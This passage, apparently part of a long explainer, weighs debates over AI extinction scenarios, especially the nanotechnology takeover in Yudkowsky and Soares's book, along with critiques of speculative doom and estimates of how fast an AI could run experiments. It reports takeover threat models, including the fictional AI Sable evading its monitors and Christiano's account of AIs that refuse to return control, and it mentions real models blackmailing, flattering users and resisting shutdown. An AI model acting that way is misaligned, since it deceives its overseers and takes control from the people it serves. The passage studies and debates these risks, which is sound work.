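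In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse such a change. He imagined people handing over their work to 100 billion AI workers. They would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to take it back. By then, AIs with no wish to return control would be doing almost everything in the world. This route requires AI good enough to do most human work and people willing to depend on it, but no new chemistry.

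Some readers missed how badly the less dramatic story ended. Dylan Matthews, writing for Vox, described the first part as human irrelevance and took "influence" in the second to mean persuasion. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Shulman blamed Christiano's wording. He thought it led readers to believe that no robot armies would seize control, when the scenario ended with AIs holding military power and dispossessing humanity.

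Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and he conceded that phrases such as "lots of obvious destruction" were an understatement. He had focused on the earlier stage, when people could still do something, because he thought it would be far too late by the time robot armies were killing everyone. He added that people would be in trouble with or without a literal army.

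Christiano's experience is a warning to anyone looking for a more ordinary substitute. He wasn't trying to hide the worst outcome, but a professional journalist still thought he was describing a milder danger than the one he had in mind. Readers of Yudkowsky's scenario are unlikely to miss that everyone dies.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that any vivid story about one risk could lead readers to think it was the main or only one. He listed several risks that Christiano's story left out or didn't emphasize, including AI-driven propaganda that makes people effectively insane and a country that lets a single AI run its whole economy. His worry applies at least as strongly to nanotechnology stories. The obvious remedy is to describe several routes to catastrophe and say plainly that none of them is a prediction.

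Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give, together with easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI escapes control. He thinks many people have mistakenly dismissed the risk of extinction because they find a rogue AI implausible. His argument doesn't depend on a rogue AI, but anyone who makes it without nanotechnology has to name other dangerous technologies that would become easier to make.

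### A more familiar Sable

The careers charity 80,000 Hours faced a similar choice when its video series AI in Context retold the story of Sable. It had forty minutes for the story and the book's main arguments, and it published a list of eight key differences from the book's version. It said that some changes made the story simpler, others made Sable more like current AI systems, and several did both.

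| | Sable in the book | Sable in the video |
|---|---|---|
| How it reasons | Mostly in long lists of numbers that people can't read | In tokens, the pieces of text that language models use |
| How it runs | As one mind spread across 200,000 chips | As many separate copies |
| How it changes itself | By thinking in ways that influence its next round of training | By fine-tuning its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour |

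The other differences on the list are of the same kind. In the book, for instance, Sable has a more human-like long-term memory, and it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but doesn't, to avoid attention. None of the eight differences concerns nanotechnology. With the changes, viewers have to believe less about the AI itself, which reviewers such as Alexander and Collier had found the hardest part of the book to accept.

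The page that goes with the video, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, has a set of references on how realistic the story is. They cover topics such as AIs resisting shutdown, scheming against their developers and recognizing that they are being tested, so viewers can compare parts of the plot with what researchers have reported about real models. None of these references covers the molecular machines at the end of the book.

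Making Sable more familiar creates a problem for the plot. In the book, Sable escapes notice partly because its monitors stop recognizing its thoughts. An AI that reasons in text leaves a record that people might be able to read, so a retelling needs another reason why nobody stops it. The video's makers say their changes are not a criticism of the book's realism.

### Saying what one believes

Some advocates think this search for normal-sounding examples has gone too far. One LessWrong commenter argued that the defining feature of AGI is that it makes other new technologies possible, so people can't prepare for it if they refuse to discuss anything that sounds like science fiction. Some hazards have no normal-sounding equivalent, so an advocate who wants to sound normal has to leave them out or replace them with much weaker arguments.

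Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point with the atomic bomb, which most people first heard of on the morning of August 6, 1945. Anyone who had insisted a few years earlier on examples of what people could already do would have left out the most important weapon of the century. This is a good reason not to treat familiar examples as a full account of what an AI could do, but a weaker reason to believe in any particular unfamiliar one.

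The LessWrong commenter also doubted that advocates could begin with ordinary dangers and bring in stranger ones once people were convinced. Most of the discussion is public, so newcomers can read what insiders say to each other. If newcomers find that their recruiters had a different worry all along, they may feel manipulated and stop trusting the recruiters. Candid writing might also attract able people who can tell when an argument has been softened. The commenter advised anyone who expects nanotechnology to matter to at least mention it, and to admit that it sounds strange, even when their argument doesn't depend on it.

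The pseudonymous writer skluug made a similar complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum about advocates who insist that AI risk is nothing like the *Terminator* films. In the first film, the AI Skynet decides to exterminate people because it sees them as a threat, which is close to what many researchers fear. Skluug argues that denying the resemblance is dishonest, and that it is short-sighted because the same advocates then describe machines wiping out humanity. Their audience may wonder whether it has misunderstood or whether someone is hiding something.

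Skluug argues, without using nanotechnology, that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals. Skluug also doesn't think the case requires superintelligence, and notes that Skynet never does anything as clever as inventing a decisive new technology. An advocate can therefore be frank about extinction without mentioning nanotechnology.

Whether it is honest to leave out nanotechnology depends on what the speaker believes. Leplen and Ricón hide nothing when they leave out a technology they doubt. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, so he would mislead people if he presented ransomware as his main fear. He could still begin with ransomware if he also said he expected something much worse. This is roughly what the reader whose request prompted the LessWrong comment wanted. That reader asked for gentler introductions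 but said that nobody should misrepresent their beliefs.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about emphasis and what audiences will accept. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a similar split between moderates, who think a cautious tone keeps academics and officials willing to talk, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages. He writes that each side sincerely believes its own position and also happens to think that position makes better publicity. That coincidence is a good reason to be wary of both sides' claims about audiences.

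## The case that speculative doom scenarios distort the field

A more familiar example would not satisfy every critic, because some object to any argument that starts from an imagined catastrophe, whether the AI wins with molecular machines, ransomware or robot armies. They complain that such scenarios rest on false premises, draw attention away from present harms, hand power to technology companies, and cannot be tested. Critics often mix these complaints together, but each needs a separate answer, because a scenario could be well founded and still help the wrong people, or impossible to test and still true.

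### Nordmann's "if and then"

Philosophers were already making this objection about nanotechnology in the 2000s. In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007) complained that ethicists were debating technologies nobody had as though they were about to arrive. His main target was human enhancement, such as mind-reading machines and an end to ageing, but he also discussed molecular manufacturing and AI. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, reports that Nordmann began at a meeting on the ethics of human enhancement by saying that he wasn't really in favour of studying the subject.

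An "if and then" statement starts with something that might become possible and ends with something people must do now. In one of Nordmann's examples, if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of abundance and reorganize our economies. The instruction is stated as if the guess about molecular manufacturing were already established, so that "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

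Nordmann thinks people may reasonably ask whether withholding immortality would amount to murder if we could ever provide it. But he objects when someone accuses people of complicity in murder today for doubting that the research will work.

People drop the "if" from a speculative claim in several ways, one of which is to extend a trend. In 2002, totally immobilized patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute by concentrating, and four years later they could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replies that no trend leads from operating a device by concentration to communicating thoughts as speech does.

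Others shift the burden of proof. In 2006, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away seemed at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thinks Bostrom treats the two outcomes as equally likely because nobody can rule either out. He compares this to telling biologists they must accept creationism as one more unproven theory because they can't prove evolution absolutely. He is right that failing to rule something out doesn't show how likely it is. But he is hard on Bostrom, who only asked people to consider the possibility.

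People also confuse what physics allows with what anyone can build. Nordmann calls these physical possibility and technical possibility, and the gap between them is the weak point of the lower-bound argument. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap but guess that a superintelligence could overcome it. This adds a second condition to their argument, which is now that everyone might die if someone builds a superintelligence and if it can then build replicators. A listener who forgets either condition will think the danger is more certain than the argument supports.

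Nordmann's second main charge is that people squander scarce ethical concern on incredible futures. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, which can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He also says that molecular manufacturing drew attention away from the new materials nanotechnologists were actually developing, even though few technical developments of the twentieth century had mattered more than plastics, an earlier new material. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) repeated the warning in Nature Nanotechnology.

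His third argument is that we cannot intelligibly imagine ourselves as something other than what we are. It may count against visions of enhanced humans, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which is easy to understand.

Nordmann doesn't want people to ignore the future. He approves of how people approached global warming, because they first asked whether the trend was real and then what might slow it, without assuming any scientific breakthrough. He also allows philosophers their evil demons and brains in vats, which they learn from without believing. He accepts molecular manufacturing on the same terms, as a backdrop against which a society can think about itself. Yudkowsky and Soares want more from their story, which they hope will help persuade people to stop a real industry.

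### Waiting until the technology exists

In 2008 another philosopher replied to Nordmann in the same journal, NanoEthics. She argued that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction and thought people should concentrate on whatever matters most, even if it is not happening now or is not the most likely thing to happen. If an outcome would be bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning favours preparing for it even when it is very unlikely.

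Her last point is strong when the outcome is extinction. With about eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-hundred chance amounts to 80 million. Either figure would justify some attention to the nanotechnology scenario, but in very different amounts, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Anyone who tries to find out has to ask, as Nordmann does, what present evidence there is that the "if" will come true.

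The best argument against waiting for problems to appear is that it fails when a danger kills everyone the first time. As an example of patience, Nordmann describes how ethicists waited for a genuine nanotechnological problem and eventually got one, the toxicity of nanoparticles. Waiting works for that kind of problem because doctors can notice the first injuries and regulators can respond. Refusing on principle to think about technology that nobody has built would also keep people from preparing for any new technological danger, since every technology is unbuilt at first.

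Nordmann could answer that he judges whether an extrapolation is reasonable by checking whether it underlies research that somebody is funding now. AI passes this test easily. Molecular nanotechnology would have had trouble passing in 2015, when GiveWell found no focused effort to develop it, but it does better now that a company in Ottawa is paying for experiments in mechanosynthesis. Machines that copy themselves in the open air still fail. The test has an obvious weakness, because it tracks what people are funding and the nanotechnology scenario concerns research that an AI would do in secret.

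Some philosophers would allow speculation but limit the conclusions people draw from it. Armin Grunwald thinks it has a place in reflection on future technology if people make clear what kind of knowledge it offers, but he calls it exploratory philosophy and says it can never be applied ethics. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School similarly argues that the more people have to guess about a technology's features, the more they should keep to theoretical conclusions and avoid giving practical advice. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* is more favorable to speculation, arguing that it can bring out values and questions people would otherwise miss.

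Under the Oxford rule, a speaker could use diamondoid bacteria to explain what it would mean for an AI to stop needing people, but not to justify a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares's drastic practical recommendation, that nobody should build a superintelligence, would have to rest on something better established than diamondoid bacteria, and they say it does.

### What 81 papers left out

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a literature review in the journal AI and Ethics, examines what academics take for granted when they write about AI escaping human control. It extends Nordmann's objection to cover AI. Reinhard Heil had commented on Nordmann's paper almost twenty years earlier.

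On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic work. They looked for articles that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", and for phrases such as "rogue AI". The search produced 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, read the available abstracts of the remaining 188, and kept 110 articles. They dropped 29 of these while reading them, which left 81. At least two of the three read every article in the final set.

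Bareis and colleagues found that writers often define AI by its contest with humans, citing its victories in games and its benchmark scores. A considerable share of the articles associate loss of control with consciousness, self-awareness or some other inner state, usually without evidence that a machine could have one. Many calculate when disaster will come or how likely it is. The researchers suspect that such numbers make the writers look like experts on the future and make action seem urgent.

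Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the articles discuss the material and social conditions that AI depends on, such as chips, training data, server farms, investment and politics. Instead, the articles treat AI as something that grows more capable by itself. The few exceptions include an article by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that any way of improving AI will eventually be constrained by limited resources and the laws of physics.

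They recommend that researchers and policymakers spend less effort on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society now, since any future AI would have to develop from those conditions. To help, they list questions to ask about a doom scenario. Does the writer discuss who owns the infrastructure? Does the writer treat the catastrophe as a calculable event? Does anyone have a financial or political interest in the attention the scenario gets?

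These questions are worth asking about the nanotechnology scenario too, though Bareis and colleagues mention nanotechnology only in their bibliography, in the entry for Nordmann's paper. In *AGI Ruin*, the AI begins with commercial suppliers, a human helper and somebody else's computers. People control each of these, and could refuse, become suspicious or cut the AI off. All these constraints disappear from the story once the nanomachines can supply themselves, and Bareis and colleagues would have reason to distrust that step.

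Their evidence about the wider field is weaker than their conclusions. They say AI catastrophe is better described as a "wishful worry", a problem it would be nice to have instead of real ones, than as a plausible development that policymakers should prioritise. But they show only that writers seldom discuss the necessary conditions, which leaves the argument for catastrophe unsupported. To show that a premise is false, they would need evidence that the chips, money or electricity will run out too soon, which a survey of omissions can't provide. Some omissions may also reflect an ordinary division of labour. A philosopher asking whether an AI's goals could drift from its makers' goals doesn't have to explain how chip factories work.

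The review also covers a small and unrepresentative part of the debate. The three authors chose peer-reviewed articles because they hoped to find careful arguments, and they acknowledge that the databases don't cover every view. That excluded blogs, forums and books, where most discussion of the nanotechnology scenario has taken place. *AGI Ruin* would not have qualified, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out a year after the search.

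Several of the articles in the review cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061. If that forecast is roughly right, Bostrom was sensible to ask people in 2006 to consider the possibility, and ethicists who waited for it to happen would have started work very late.

### Transhumanists and their critics

Other critics question where the premises came from. The philosopher Émile Torres called the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" "patently ridiculous" and used it as a reason to dismiss AI risk, according to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the 2023 review of the Nanofactory Collaboration's work. The review also criticized the technology but, unlike ridicule alone, gave readers evidence to check. Even if the phrase deserves ridicule, an AI might be dangerous without such machines.

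Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, also lists Yudkowsky's failed forecasts, including one that nanotechnology would suddenly emerge and kill everyone by 2010. Like the Guardian, Torres confuses the arrival of nanotechnology with extinction, but the wider point about Yudkowsky's record is fair.

In 2024 Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru traced fears and hopes about advanced AI to a family of movements they call TESCREAL. As Bareis and colleagues explain, the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people much longer lives and greater abilities. Bareis and colleagues define longtermists as people who value the lives of all possible future people above those of people now living, though many longtermists would reject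 that wording. Torres has argued in Truthdig that when people in Silicon Valley with these views speak of fearing extinction, they don't mean what the public thinks they mean.

Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative, since the beliefs it covers are only loosely connected. But the shared history it implies is largely accurate for the nanotechnology scenario. Yudkowsky developed his early fears about molecular machines on a transhumanist mailing list, among people who also hoped the same technology would transform human life. Nordmann had noticed the same overlap of hopes and fears in debates about human enhancement. He observed that even people who reject a promised future with moral outrage make it more credible, because they accept that it is coming.

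An idea's origins can't show that it is false, and chemists would have to test mechanosynthesis in the same way whoever had first supported it. But origins matter when a claim depends on somebody's judgement. Nobody outside can check Yudkowsky and Soares's "best guess" that a superintelligence could build replicators, so readers have to decide how far to trust it. Yudkowsky's history is relevant to that decision because he came to the subject already convinced that the technology was close and enormously powerful, and he was wrong that it was close.

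### Attention and power

Some critics worry that doom scenarios draw attention away from specific problems. Bareis and colleagues mention the growing power of large technology companies, society's dependence on infrastructure those companies own, and the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups. These are already happening, so nobody has to accept a chain of assumptions about the future to care about them.

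The complaint rests on the assumption that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. It might, since a parliamentary committee has limited hours. But a frightening story could also make people take an obscure subject seriously and then notice its everyday problems. Only evidence about real audiences can show which effect is stronger, and experimenters have begun to collect it. Even if the supply of attention is fixed, how people should divide it depends on how bad and how likely each harm is. The amount of attention involved also varies greatly. The researcher who tentatively proposed more work on nanotechnology strategy had two or three people in mind, which would take little away from research on policing.

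In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature reported that many AI researchers and ethicists were frustrated by doomsday talk, and gave two reasons concerning power. The first is that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete to develop and control it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that the talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about risks and rules. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York that studies AI's social effects, told the journal that industry leaders' open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

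Yudkowsky's own history illustrates the first danger, since his fear of nanotechnology in 1999 gave him a reason to hurry with AI. A government that believed the nanotechnology scenario could hurry too, because whoever controlled the AI in that scenario would also control the weapons. Yudkowsky now says that nobody could control it, but people may forget that warning when they remember the weapon.

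The claim that doom talk weakens regulation is harder to defend. Bareis and colleagues themselves discuss SB 1047, a Californian bill that supporters justified partly by the risk of catastrophic harm from future AI models. It proposed an oversight board, compulsory safety testing and legal liability for large technology companies. The governor rejected it, but companies that wanted to avoid regulation had little reason to welcome the fears behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to end the race for superintelligence, which would be much worse for those companies. Talk of catastrophe can evidently lead to demands for strict rules as well as to investment. Which effect is stronger may depend on who is talking and what they ask for.

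Bareis and colleagues blur this difference when they name the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among people who helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policy. Andreessen has publicly rejected the idea that AI will kill everyone. He and Yudkowsky both expect AI to become extremely powerful, but want governments to respond in opposite ways.

Kak's point about expertise is that if the people who build AI also decide which dangers count, they may overlook dangers that mostly affect others, whatever their motives. The sensible response is to bring more people into the discussion. For the nanotechnology scenario, that would include surface chemists and microbiologists, who can help judge whether such machines could work and have mostly been absent from the argument.

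### Can anyone test it?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares protect their theory from evidence. The three have a stake in the answer because they work at Mechanize, an AI company, and they acknowledge at the start that critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. Their essay is about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it doesn't discuss nanotechnology. It concentrates on the book's claim that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have goals very different from human ones.

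Barnett and colleagues want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to predict something about the AIs that people already have. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask the two to produce a hostile superintelligence. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence of "alien drives", including a model that resorted to blackmail, one that made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and one that flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, bigotry and flattery are all thoroughly human. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that good behavior is weak evidence, because companies trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

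If bad behaviour supports a theory and good behaviour hardly counts against it, the theory has a real weakness, because little could change its supporters' minds. But the cookie comparison is too simple, because people know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison each other, and they have no such record for systems that companies train to please. Trained friendliness is weaker evidence than spontaneous friendliness, though it is still some evidence.

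Barnett and colleagues also doubt that humanity gets only one try at making a superintelligence safe. They expect a long middle stage in which AIs, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that stage, people could find and correct faults. One LessWrong user replied that success with weak AIs doesn't show that the same methods will hold when failure is fatal. Each side is predicting how well lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and neither can yet test its prediction on a superintelligence.

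Participants in an earlier LessWrong exchange disagreed about what "unfalsifiable" means. A defender of the gloomy view argued that whether a prediction is risky depends on what it is compared with, using the example of a dog in a burning room. Predicting that the dog will die is risky compared with predicting that the fire will go out, but not compared with predicting a bigger fire that somehow spares the dog. In the same way, the defender said, people who fear AI have made testable predictions compared with anyone who thought AGI was impossible in our lifetimes. Another participant objected that a theory can be untestable without being compared with anything. Looking up can disprove the claim that the sky is green, but nothing can disprove the claim that it might or might not be green.

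A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the demand for only empirical evidence. Arguments can also be judged on their merits, and a claim that nobody can yet test may still be true. The essay's complaint about missing evidence is strongest against confident predictions. Claiming that a superintelligence might kill everyone requires much less evidence than claiming that it almost certainly would.

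Parts of the nanotechnology scenario are easier to test than claims about an AI's motives. Chemists can investigate whether enzymes could build diamond, and the Ottawa experimenters have already tested whether a tool can carry carbon to a chosen spot and release it. But when proponents add that a superintelligence would find something just as powerful if this technology failed, no result in chemistry could count against them. That claim may be correct, but successes in chemistry can't support it either. To answer Barnett and colleagues, proponents could make predictions about developments short of disaster, such as how many laboratory trials an AI will need to get a new kind of molecular machine working.

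## How fast could an AI develop such technology?

The computational physicist who reviewed the Nanofactory Collaboration's work in 2023 guessed that molecular machines were 60 years away at the current pace of human research. Yudkowsky could accept that figure and still expect an AI to be far quicker. Someone who expects a superintelligence to build the machines in months may agree with the physicist about the chemistry but disagree about how far reasoning can replace experiment.

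The scenario depends on speed because the longer the technology takes to develop, the more chances people have to notice something odd and stop the AI.

### A toy calculation

Suppose, purely as a toy example, that building the first replicator takes 1,000 experiments of one day each, and that each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Suppose also that human researchers think for two days about every result. With *N* experiments, each taking *e* days to run and *h* days to think about, the project takes

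T = N(e + h),

which comes to 3,000 days, or a little over eight years.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence running on existing hardware could probably think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, two days of thought would take 17 seconds, and the project would take 1,000 days and about five hours. Even faster thought could save at most those five hours.

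| Toy project | Total time |
|---|---|
| People do the thinking | 3,000 days |
| Thinking takes no time | 1,000 days |
| Thinking takes no time, and the AI needs a tenth as many experiments | 100 days |
| Thinking takes no time, and the AI needs a hundredth as many | 10 days |

Sceptics can therefore accept that the AI thinks arbitrarily fast and still expect the project to take years. The AI could finish in weeks only if it needed far fewer experiments or found much faster ones. Running experiments in parallel helps only when they don't depend on each other's results, so the important number is how many rounds of testing must happen in sequence, which nobody knows for a real replicator.

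### How thinking could save experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to a shopping trip with two hours of travel by horse and one hour in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to an hour and twelve minutes, because the time in the store stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would do better than the shopper, because a scientist can sometimes avoid an experiment by thinking harder.

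An AI may be able to find the answer in old observations. It may also be able to replace a slow test with a faster one, or with several quick, unreliable tests that together are as good. It could test many things at once and interpret data that people would find too laborious to work through. If it couldn't tell which of ten guesses was right, it could build a device that would work whichever one was right. Engineers did something like this with GPS satellites, which they programmed with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't.

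Hedging of this kind works best when there are few unknowns. Five independent questions with ten plausible answers each give 100,000 combinations of answers. A designer who can't deal with the questions separately will struggle to build one device that works for every combination.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect biology to provide the first stage of manufacturing, so the AI wouldn't have to build a factory before testing anything. They suggest that it could ask a laboratory for one bacterium that makes many compounds, instead of ordering each separately, or for a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so it wouldn't have to wait for technicians. Some automation of this sort already exists. The developers of one machine say it turns emailed genetic sequences into proteins and other products in a day or two without human help, work that once took weeks or months.

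The historical examples are mixed. Planners expected the Human Genome Project to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, after eleven years of earlier work. The whole project took only 13 per cent less time than planned.

Einstein is a better example because he found a mistake in one of his predictions by reasoning, before anyone had managed to measure the effect. In 1911 he calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight and got about half the right answer. He corrected the figure in 1915, when he completed general relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example somewhat differently. They say astronomers took eight years to test the theory on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919, and that careful thinkers could already tell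 it was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years only make sense if one counts from 1911, when the theory was still incomplete.

Yudkowsky once went further and suggested that a superintelligence could hypothesize general relativity after seeing a few frames of webcam video. The physicist who reviewed the nanofactory work has argued against this at length, but also pointed out that an AI with internet access could look the theory up. Designing a molecular machine differs from Einstein's search for an unknown law because physicists already know the laws that govern the machine. The hard part is working out what those laws imply for thousands of particular atoms.

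Space probes are a closer comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers can't cheaply experiment with probes, so they work hard to get the design right before launch. But those engineers use parts that have been tested on Earth, often for years, and a designer of molecular machines would have few tested parts.

### Where calculation runs out

In 2023 a critic of the scenario made a similar point by comparing nanomachines with electronics. An experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers make very predictable chips. No such components exist for nanomachines, so an AI would need people to make its parts and report how they failed. The critic assumed for the sake of argument that self-replicating machines were possible, but still thought an AI couldn't build them without years of help from first-rate human laboratories. The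 AI couldn't easily disguise the work either, since unrelated experiments wouldn't produce the data it needed.

An AI could try to simulate the parts, but it couldn't do so exactly for anything large. In quantum mechanics, an exact simulation has to store a number for every combination of places where the electrons could all be. If each of an electron's three coordinates can take ten values, one electron needs 1,000 numbers. The two electrons in a helium atom need a million, and the twelve in a pair of carbon atoms need 10³⁶, far more than any computer can hold.

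Chemists have much better methods than this crude grid and can treat small molecules almost exactly, but they have to approximate for anything the size of a machine part. A commenter on one of Drexler's LessWrong posts explained that the running time of useful approximations grows with the third or fourth power of the system's size, so a part ten times as large takes 1,000 or 10,000 times as long. The errors in these approximations can also be larger than the energy difference that decides which reaction happens. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed about fiftyfold. In the Ottawa experiments with carbon on silicon, two estimated bond strengths differed by only 0.06 electronvolts, and the difference favoured the wrong outcome.

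The commenter expected AI to be very useful for designing larger, stiffer parts, since simpler calculations are good enough for those. But the commenter thought making the first ones would still take years of laboratory work, whether a human or a machine did it.

These limits constrain an AI less than they seem to. As one reader of the 2023 critique noted, it would need the slow calculations only for its basic building blocks. Engineers similarly model a transistor in detail, then use a simplified version to design a whole circuit. An AI could check a fast method against a slower, more accurate one or against published measurements. It could also avoid reactions whose outcome is hard to predict and choose ones that strongly favor the right outcome. A superintelligence would probably be good at all of this, and each of these methods would reduce the number of experiments it needed.

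A superintelligence could still lack facts it needs to develop the technology. Another commenter on Drexler's post described the published record as a mess of papers from laboratories with different equipment and technicians. A superintelligence might be able to list every explanation consistent with those papers without being able to tell which was true. More intelligence would help it choose the most informative next experiment, but somebody would still have to run it.

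The physicist also points out that laboratory work is slow. A program can play a hundred thousand practice games of Go a minute, but scientists have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain instruments and trace contamination. High-quality simulations can also take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Robots might remove many of the human delays, but somebody would first have to build the robotic laboratory without nanotechnology.

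The physicist's detailed estimate of how much AI would help covers only the next decade or so and assumes no intelligence explosion, in which AIs would rapidly improve themselves. It is therefore a poor answer to Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence. The physicist also briefly considered more advanced AI, and still expected experiments to be extremely slow compared with games of Go.

### What proteins have shown

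Yudkowsky answered the 2023 critique with his usual example of protein folding, saying that the critic's style of reasoning would also have ruled out solving that problem. In 2008 he himself had thought solving it was the least likely step on an AI's path to nanotechnology, and had argued only that a superintelligence could solve special cases, using proteins chosen because they folded predictably. AlphaFold 2, which is far from a superintelligence, was later able to predict the shapes of natural proteins in general.

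This answers the old objection that folding is too complicated to predict. It also weakens the argument from exact simulation, because AlphaFold 2 worked from patterns in known structures and didn't have to follow every electron. But AlphaFold 2 reduces the need for new experiments by drawing on a great many past ones, which a designer of diamond machines couldn't do.

Designing new proteins is closer to what the scenario requires, and AI has become good at that too. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets. The models ran existing design programs with very little human involvement, and two outside companies made and tested the proteins. The models produced at least one working design for 14 of the 15 targets. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) attached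 to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent, according to Anthropic. One of the models reached 35 per cent when it worked on a single target at a time.

The models finished each set of designs in 24 to 48 hours, work that used to take specialists weeks or months. Checking designs in a laboratory still takes weeks, so testing takes most of the time once design is fast, as in the toy project. The result also supports the fast view somewhat, because the models found binders for nearly every target in one round of tests.

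One round of testing is still very different from none. Suppose a machine has 20 new parts, each as hard to design as one of these proteins. If an AI had to build it from one untested design per part, each with a 35 per cent chance of working, all the parts would work about once in a billion attempts. If the AI could instead test dozens of designs for each part at the same time, and found a working design for 14 parts out of 15 on average, it would have a full set after a single round about a quarter of the time. (Both figures assume that the parts succeed or fail independently.) It would then need further rounds to make the parts work together. These results therefore make a plan with few rounds of testing more believable, but they count against a plan that skips testing.

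The failures were hard to predict. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein clearly worked. On a protein involved in inflammation, the less capable of the two models succeeded and the more capable one failed, and Anthropic isn't sure why. The models produced only three binders, of modest strength, for a human-designed protein with no natural counterpart. They may do worse on targets less like natural proteins, though one target is very little evidence.

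Sticking to something is also a simple job for a protein, and Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports a harder one. Doudna and her team used an AI-powered platform to design a new enzyme that binds to DNA and cuts it. This partly answers the objection that AI can predict a protein's shape but not what it does. But the enzyme belongs to a natural family, and cutting DNA in water is very different from the diamond chemistry that bhauth argued enzymes can't do.

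### Laboratories and mathematics

Much of the time an experiment takes is spent waiting for reasons unrelated to the experiment. In a second test, Anthropic gave a newer model the raw measurements of a chemical sample from a contract laboratory. Within 23 minutes, the model had calculated the sample's purity as 96.4 per cent, close to the laboratory's figure of 96.33. The laboratory had finished its report four days after the first measurement. Its staff spent only about two minutes processing each spectrum of the main kind by hand, so the model was slower at that step. The four days were mostly waiting, because the staff handle samples one at a time and other work comes up in between.

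An AI with its own laboratory could avoid much of that waiting without being more intelligent. In the toy project, this would shorten each experiment but wouldn't change the number of experiments. People or robots would still have to handle the samples, though. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Yuval Elani of Imperial College London says that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Anthropic says it is investing in hardware that would let AI agents operate physical devices safely.

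Mathematics has moved much faster because it doesn't require a laboratory. According to Anthropic, by August 2026 AI agents were solving several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős each month, including some that had been open for decades. A computer can quickly check a proof written in a suitable formal language. If each test in the toy project took one minute instead of one day, an AI that thought instantly would finish all 1,000 in under 17 hours. It would look very fast even if it needed as many tests as a human chemist.

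Progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AIs can reason well, but we can learn little from it about how many experiments they could do without. Programming has the same advantage, since programmers can usually run their code as soon as they write it. Anthropic launched its research tool Claude Science with a marketing image that, according to R&D World, compares AI's ability in scientific research with its earlier progress in coding. That comparison holds for laboratory science only if slow tests won't hold AI back much, which is the point in dispute.

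### The enzyme dispute

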